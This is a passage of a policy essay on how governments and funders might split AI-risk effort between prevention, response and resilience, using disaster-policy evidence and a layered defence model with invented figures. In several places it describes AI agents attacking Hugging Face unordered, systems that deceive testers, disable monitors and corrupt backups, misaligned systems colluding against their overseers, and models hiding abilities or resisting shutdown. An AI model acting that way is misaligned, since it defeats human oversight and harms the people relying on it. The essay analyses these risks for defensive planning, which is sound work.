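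Some people may also fear that preparing for failure will excuse lax prevention. Kapoor and Narayanan present resilience as an alternative to restricting companies, and count its lack of costs to those companies as an advantage. A developer could use the same argument against a safety law. But there seems to be no evidence that any developer has cut its testing because hospitals or governments were better prepared. A hospital's backups would save a developer money only if the developer would otherwise have had to pay for the hospital's losses. Mengesha worries about the reverse, that a lack of resilience forces governments to rely more and more on prevention, which can't remove all the risk.

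### What voters reward

Politicians may neglect preparedness because it wins them no votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested this with county-level data on votes, disaster damage and federal spending for the US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It examined whether the president's party did better in a county when that county received more federal money. It compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, so lasting differences between counties can't explain the results.

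An increase in disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in vote share for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Government spending matched these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year for relief and $195 million for preparedness between 1985 and 2004, a ratio of almost 16 to 1.

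Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much damage preparedness prevented. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the following cycle by about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. They put the total at about $15 per dollar when later years are included. This is an average, so the next project would probably return less if governments had already chosen the best ones.

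The $15 figure is mainly evidence for projects like levees and is little help in valuing an AI tabletop exercise. Healy and Malhotra count flood control and other physical works as "preparedness". When they separated out spending on better emergency response, such as training and contingency planning, they found no detectable effect on damage. That estimate is imprecise and covers only property and crops, so the training may still have saved lives.

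They also tested possible reasons why voters behaved this way. Large preparedness projects won no more votes than small ones, and finishing a project within one presidential term made no difference to votes. Voters rewarded relief only when it came as direct payments to individuals, not as shared benefits such as debris clearing. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness in that form.

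Surveys, however, suggest that voters value preparedness. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) describes research in which Americans allocated 48% of funding to preparedness, far more than the country spends now. Majorities across parties and education levels favoured prevention. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* blames legislators, who typically assume that the public cares more about help after a disaster.

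Both kinds of evidence could be right, because it is easier for people to support preparedness in a survey than to notice it when they vote. If so, politicians might gain votes by making it more visible. In the late 1990s, a FEMA programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each for local projects involving businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the vote share of the president's party was 1.9 percentage points more favourable there than in other counties. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because they couldn't rule out other causes.

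In disaster policy, relief crowds out work done before a disaster, whereas AI governance concentrates on prevention. One reason may be that governments can regulate AI developers, who then pay much of the cost of prevention, while no regulation can stop a hurricane. AI has also not yet caused a disaster with thousands of identifiable victims, so politicians have had little relief to hand out.

Airport security may be a closer comparison. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US government invested heavily in preventing further attacks on passenger jets. Healy and Malhotra attribute this partly to how visible airport security is. Tests of frontier models are similarly visible and take place at a few companies. If AI disasters become common, relief payments could grow quickly and leave less money for prevention and preparedness.

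### Telling the explanations apart

These signs would help a funder or government work out which explanation applies in a particular case.

| Explanation | Sign that it is at work | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Companies would pay if their competitors had to | A levy or a common legal duty |
| Uncertain thresholds | Organisations agree on a goal, pledge too little and deliver less | Agreed triggers, with penalties for inaction |
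| Too many organisations, weak state capacity | Approved money goes unspent and posts stay empty | More staff and central services |
| Companies' wish for discretion | A company refuses to file a plan even in confidence | Compulsory confidential filing |
| Easier measurement of tests | Funding rises once preparedness has comparable figures | Timed recoveries and exercises |
| Belief that recovery is impossible | Support rises when people consider a smaller event | A named event for each budget request |
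| Fear of excusing lax prevention | Critics relent once preventive duties are secure | Both kinds of duty in one law |
| Lack of political reward | Ministers publicise relief and quietly cut planning | Visible local projects |

One symptom can fit several explanations. A ministry with no emergency planners probably lacks capacity if it advertised the posts and found nobody suitable. If the minister instead spent the money on a testing laboratory that he could open before an election, political reward is a better explanation, and making hiring easier would not help.

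### Did the incidents of 2026 make a difference?

A focusing event is a sudden, visible failure that moves a neglected problem up the political agenda. According to Mengesha, many researchers expect costlier policies to become feasible only after AI incidents. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argues that a crisis can weaken vetoes and speed up decisions, as happened after the Chernobyl disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. It adds that crises often produce new rules, but not reliably good ones.

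Hurricane Katrina shows how a disaster can prompt action on a known risk, and how quickly concern can fade. Experts had called flooding in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Katrina hit New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control. In New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities in late 2006. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

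Capacity can lag far behind an announcement. The federal government began improving New Orleans's flood defences after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. It first expected to finish in 1978, then in 1991 and finally in 2008, and the work was still incomplete when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

The AI incidents of 2026 certainly received attention. The table lists some of the main responses after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

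| Response | Kind | What existed by early December |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Mainly prevention | A signed agreement; companies had until 31 December to hire auditors |
| US agencies' practices for AI incidents | Mainly mitigation and preparedness | Published voluntary guidance |
| UK plan for incidents with AI agents | Preparedness | Work in progress, with no public exercise |
| UK funding for the AI Security Institute and a biological laboratory | Mixed | A promise of £220 million |
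| US–China incident channel | Preparedness | An agreement to set it up |

Mitigation and preparedness feature more prominently here than in most earlier AI policy, but apart from the guidance, the table consists mainly of promises and unfinished work. Publishing guidance is much easier than training the people who would have to follow it. The clearest immediate changes in company behavior were the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, which were mostly temporary.

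The timing doesn't prove that the incidents caused these responses. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May, two months before the attack. OpenAI's Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity in September, so officials may have been reacting to new capabilities as well as past failures. The UK's proposed reporting rules fit the incidents more closely, because they specifically cover loss of control over AI agents.

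In New Orleans, public concern about flood protection had largely faded within three years. By the summer of 2029, three years after the 2026 incidents, it should be possible to see whether the UK has rehearsed its plan and whether officials in Washington and Beijing still answer test calls.

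## Deciding how to divide the effort

It makes sense to correct the causes of an uneven split only if the split is wrong. That depends on how much good additional effort would do in each area. If sixteen of a ministry's twenty specialists test models and four plan for emergencies, the ratio alone doesn't show whether a twenty-first would do more good testing or planning.

### Three layers of defence

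Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), offer a simple way to compare such returns. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe happens at all, response lowers the chance that it becomes global, and resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. The probability of extinction from a given risk is then

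p = c × g × e

where *c* is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, *g* the chance that it then gets past response, and *e* the chance that it then gets past resilience.

The formula also works for smaller disasters, with lasting damage in place of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify stopping an escaped AI agent before it causes a catastrophe as prevention, but under the timing rule it is mitigation because the agent has already escaped. The examples below follow the timing rule, so *c* is the chance of the harmful event, and the other two layers consist of mitigation and the preparedness that makes it possible.

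Halving any of the three chances halves the final risk, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare relative changes. Cutting *c* from 2% to 1% does as much good as cutting *g* from 80% to 40%, although the second change looks far larger. They also advise against spending on a layer that is almost certain to fail. For example, once a large asteroid hits the Earth, hardly anything could keep the damage from becoming global, so they would put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. When every layer has a decent chance of working, a large enough budget should be split among all three, because the cheapest improvements in each layer run out.

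Suppose that spending *x* units on a layer multiplies its chance of failing by (1 + *x*) to the power −0.5 for prevention, −0.3 for response and −0.2 for resilience. These values are invented, and they make prevention the most productive layer. A funder with seven units could spend them in two ways:

- All seven on prevention leaves 8^−0.5, or 35% of the original risk.
- Four on prevention, two on response and one on resilience leaves 5^−0.5 × 3^−0.3 × 2^−0.2 = 0.447 × 0.719 × 0.871, or 28%.

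The second division is the best possible one for these values. A little more money would cut the remaining risk at a rate of 0.5/5 per unit in prevention, 0.3/3 in response and 0.2/2 in resilience. These rates all equal 10%, so the funder would gain nothing by moving money between layers. Prevention still gets 57% of the budget. An equal division would leave 30% of the risk, which is less than putting everything into the most productive layer would leave.

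The example also shows why a total is a poor guide to where the next unit of effort should go. After seven units on prevention, an eighth would cut the remaining risk by 6% if it went to prevention and by 19% if it went to response.

A small budget should be divided differently. With these values, the first two-thirds of a unit should all go to prevention, and resilience should get money only once the budget passes two units. The budget here is the total that everyone spends, so a small foundation that can afford one project should look at what governments and companies already spend. It may do the most good in a layer it would fund last if it were the only funder.

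The formula counts only the final outcome, so it undervalues prevention when an event does damage even if people contain it. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of happening, containment fails one time in five, and the attack costs $20 million if contained and $100 million if not. The expected loss is $3.6 million. Halving the chance of an attack saves $1.8 million, while halving the chance that containment fails saves only $0.8 million.

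### One cause that defeats every layer

Three layers that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in a thousand only if they fail independently. If a single cause has a 2% chance of occurring and defeats all three, the risk is at least 2%, twenty times as high. The formula still holds, because *g* and *e* are the chances of failure after the earlier layers have failed, but people often estimate each layer as if the others were intact.

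Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not model interactions between layers, but they discuss events that weaken several defences. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on the runway of an airport congested with flights diverted by a terrorist attack at another airport. The congestion ruled out the usual practice of keeping taxiing planes apart from those taking off. OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026 had a similar weakness, because the safeguards it had disabled would also have flagged the break-in at Hugging Face.

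Now suppose part of the risk in the seven-unit example comes from an AI system that deceives its testers, disables the monitors and corrupts the backups. Spending on response and resilience does not reduce this part of the risk. Prevention can still reduce it by keeping anyone from building such a system, and the table assumes that prevention works as well here as it does against other events. The table shows the percentage of the original risk that remains.

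| Units on prevention, response and resilience | No common cause | Common cause behind half the risk | Common cause behind all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 0, 0 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| 6, 1, 0 | 30.7 | 34.2 | 37.8 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 28.0 | 36.4 | 44.7 |

The best division in the first column is the worst in the other two. Once the common cause accounts for about 44% of the risk, that division does worse than putting all the effort into prevention.

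This strengthens the case for prevention only if the money goes toward reducing the common cause. More tests of the usual kind won't help if the system can deceive its testers. Suppose the common cause accounts for half the risk and no spending affects it. Putting everything into prevention then leaves 68% of the risk, while the 4, 2, 1 division leaves 64%, so the mixed division is slightly better again, though neither achieves much. Correlated failure is therefore a much stronger argument for research into why models deceive and how to detect it than for a bigger testing budget in general.

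The other remedy is to separate the layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn against storing the plan for a power cut on computers. A hospital can keep an offline backup, and a developer can deny its agents access to the logs that record what they do. This may take less effort than strengthening any single layer.

### Prevention first

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from a group of AI forecasters, bases its argument on the possibility that a failure could leave nobody able to repair the damage. The forecasters expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become far more capable than people. They want to be ready for a world in which "we get exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all".

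The group argues that ordinary security measures would fail against such a system. A company can usually assume that its own software, such as a spam filter, isn't working against it, that attackers have limited resources and that the law will protect it. Intelligence agencies can't assume any of this when they face another state's spies, so they put great emphasis on making sure that their own staff aren't working for the enemy. The equivalent for AI is alignment, which is done before any harmful event.

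AI-powered defences may not help either. The AI Futures Project sees no defence if the attacker's and the defender's systems are both misaligned, because the two could make a deal and ignore the people they were supposed to serve. This is the most extreme form of the common cause in the table. The group concedes that defence might be possible if only some systems were misaligned.

The group's argument is hard to rebut for an AI system that nobody can stop, but much less convincing for earlier systems. The group itself considers control measures invaluable while AI is close to human level, because they give people time to find better solutions. Many of those measures, such as monitoring an agent and cutting off its access, limit harm that has already begun.

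Perfect prevention is also unlikely. Mengesha argues that even 99% reliable prevention would probably not contain every failure. If a hundred independent events each have a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. When an event would be irreversible and better prevention is available, this is a reason to improve prevention. For other events, it is a good reason to prepare.

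### Resilience first

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the limits of what a developer can know. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe a model asked to write a persuasive email. The model lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, because only the attacker's own software connects the email to a stolen password. Refusals strict enough to prevent this fraud would also block legitimate marketing. Email filters and browser warnings work regardless of which model wrote the message.

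Narayanan and Kapoor also consider restrictions a single point of failure. If only a few companies may build powerful models, thousands of products will depend on those models and share their flaws. Computer worms in the 2000s exploited a similar dependence on Microsoft Windows. A leak of one model's weights would undo the restriction on that model, and a cheaper way to train models could undo restrictions generally. Like the AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor worry that a single cause could defeat every protection, but they think the restrictions themselves create that risk.

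In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite automated tools for finding software flaws as a precedent. These tools work on a scale no person could match and have been freely available for years. Defenders adopted them too, and had better access to the systems they were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early internet had serious security problems, with 15-year-olds able to bring down major websites.

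They reject calculations based on the probability of an AI catastrophe, since there is no comparable record of past events and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that help whether or not AI becomes superintelligent. They place three of their four groups of resilience policies in this category, with measures such as early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. They acknowledge that the fourth group, which includes releasing open models and making AI widely available for defence, could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

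The main weakness of this position is that resilience works only if people survive and can recover. The AI Futures Project also doubts that spreading AI widely would help governments respond. It asks whether sanctions on a terrorist group would be easier to tighten with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Even a ministry that doesn't write down probabilities makes implicit judgments about them. If it spends nothing on irreversible risks, it is acting as though they were negligible or impossible for it to reduce.

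Which side is right depends on how capable AI systems will become and how often people will be able to undo what the systems do. The Hugging Face incident partly supports both sides. Hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that nobody had ordered, which is what the AI Futures Project fears, but Hugging Face contained much of the damage with ordinary security work. The incident provides little evidence about far more capable systems.

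Both sides of the dispute support transparency requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and international cooperation, and the AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies". A funder who can't settle the dispute could begin with these measures.

### A mixed portfolio

The case for a mixture is that nobody knows which of these futures will arrive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. It compares defences to slices of Swiss cheese, with a serious failure happening when the holes line up. It recommends five kinds of work: testing and early warning, control of the technology itself, rules for its use in institutions, help for defenders, and resilience. It adds that resilience must not become an excuse to tolerate preventable hazards.

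By the timing rule, the first four are mainly prevention, although the third also includes incident reporting and exercises. A portfolio can therefore look balanced and still consist largely of prevention. The most serious objection to the mixed position is that the Federation doesn't recommend how much money each kind of work should get. Nearly everyone can agree to do some of each, but that won't help the ministry decide how to fill its next post.

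Jackson, writing for RAND, gives a better reason to spend on resilience. He compares four futures in which AI incidents cancel out more and more of AI's benefits. Resilience becomes more valuable as incidents grow more severe and spread more easily between organisations. If a country gained $100 billion a year from AI and lost $98 billion to incidents, cutting those losses by 5% would raise its net gain from $2 billion to $6.9 billion. But none of the four futures involves extinction, so the comparison doesn't rebut the case for putting prevention first because of extinction.

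Mengesha comes closest to a rule for dividing the effort. He still ranks prevention highest for existential risk, but he expects the next unit of effort to bring a better return if it goes to coordination and response, as with the eighth unit in the example above. He doesn't estimate either return, so his view is only a plausible judgement.

He also recommends Robust Decision Making, a method that tests each strategy against hundreds of possible futures and looks for one that performs well enough in many of them. The table of common causes allows a small version of this test, with three futures and three strategies. Putting everything into prevention can be more than 7 points worse than the best choice for a given future, and the 4, 2, 1 division can be more than 9 points worse. The 6, 1, 0 division is never more than 2.7 points worse. A funder who did not know how much of the risk came from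 a common cause could reasonably choose the 6, 1, 0 division, even though it is the best strategy in only one of the three futures.

### Three cases

The next table applies the layered model to three events. Each cell gives a layer's chance of failing before and after the same extra spending, with the relative reduction in brackets. All the figures are invented, and prevention's chance of failing falls by 20% in every row.

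| Event | Prevention | Response | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a hospital with an open-weight model | 40% to 32% (20%) | 50% to 35% (30%) | 40% to 20% (50%) |
| Escaped agent that people can stop | 10% to 8% (20%) | 60% to 30% (50%) | 30% to 24% (20%) |
| Irreversible loss of control | 1% to 0.8% (20%) | 95% to 93% (2%) | 99% to 98.5% (0.5%) |

In the cyberattack example, the developer can no longer restrict or withdraw the model, so spending money on the developer's access controls would not help the hospital. The hospital can still prevent the intrusion by patching its software and limit the spread by separating its networks. Its best purchase is an offline backup, which halves the risk of permanently losing its records.

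For the escaped agent, effort is best put into faster containment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend shortening the time between detecting a spreading danger and responding to it. Jackson suggests limits on how fast agents can act, records that link each action to a particular agent, and ways to stop one agent without stopping everything else. Stopping a single agent is hard because a data centre runs systems for many customers, and its operator may struggle to tell which system is causing the trouble. If the operator's only option is to switch off the whole building, it will probably hesitate to act.

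The third row favours prevention because the other layers hardly work, however much effort goes into them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss an AI agent that kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. People may fail to foresee the danger, the agent could become a global threat in one or two steps, and it could anticipate the survivors' plans. A 20% cut in the chance of losing control would help far more than a slightly better shelter.

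Responders may not know at first whether they are facing the second event or the third. Mengesha's example of a model that escapes but can't improve itself could look like either. So even someone who worries mainly about irreversible loss of control has reason to want a team that can cut off an agent quickly.

The table cannot show how to divide money between the rows. An irreversible loss of control is the least likely of the three but by far the worst, so its priority depends on how much weight a government gives to extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave this question open. A ministry could first decide openly what share of its effort to give irreversible risks, which is partly a political choice, and then compare returns within each share.

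### A procedure for a ministry or funder

1. Name one harmful event and the lasting damage to avoid. "AI risk" is too broad for anyone to estimate a layer's chance of failing.
2. List the layers between the two, and estimate how often each would fail once the earlier ones had failed. Use drills, recovery tests and past incidents where they exist, and a wide range where they don't.
3. Drop any layer that would almost certainly fail whatever anyone spent on it.
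4. Ask what the next hire or the next million dollars would do to each remaining layer, taking into account what others already spend there. Compare relative cuts, and count the costs that a measure imposes on companies and the public.
5. Look for causes that could defeat several layers, such as a shared network, supplier or AI model. Treat separating the layers as an option with its own price.
6. Repeat the comparison with different assumptions about common causes and about how much damage people could undo. Prefer a division that does reasonably well in all of them.
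7. Move a small part of the effort, set a date for a review, and write down what would count as failure.

Suppose the ministry follows these steps for escaped agents and moves two of its sixteen testers to emergency planning. If each specialist counts as one unit and the earlier values for prevention and response apply, prevention becomes about 6% more likely to fail and response about 10% less likely to fail. The overall risk falls by roughly 4%. This reduction is well within the error of the estimates, which is a good reason to start by moving two people instead of eight.

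The Federation of American Scientists recommends asking what evidence would challenge an assumption, and whether it would arrive in time to change course. A year without a disaster is almost no evidence that the transfer was safe. If the transfer doubled the yearly chance of a serious event from 5% to 10%, the ministry would still have a 59% chance of going five years without one, compared with 77% if it had changed nothing. The ministry therefore needs signs that would appear sooner than a disaster.

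| Sign after the transfer | What probably went wrong |
|---|---|
| Containment and recovery times are no better after a year | The new planners are producing documents that don't change what responders do |
| Developers release models before the remaining testers have reported | The loss of two testers cost more than the ministry expected |
| Reviews of incidents find that an abandoned test would have caught the problem | The ministry cut the wrong tests, or too many |
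| One fault in a drill stops both the shutdown and the recovery | The layers share a cause, so the ministry overestimated the gain |
| Models hide their abilities or resist shutdown more often | More of the risk may be irreversible, so research on deception should get more of the effort |

The first sign may only mean that the planners need more time or a different task. The second and third would justify moving at least one specialist back. The Federation of American Scientists suggests tracking the behaviour described in the last sign, along with how much AI research AI systems do themselves, so that governments can change their priorities before it is too late. It also warns of "dashboard theater", in which officials collect indicators that never affect a decision. To avoid this, the ministry should decide what number would count as each sign, and how it would respond, before anyone changes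 jobs. Once the two specialists have settled into their new posts, they and their managers will have reasons to see any result as a success.
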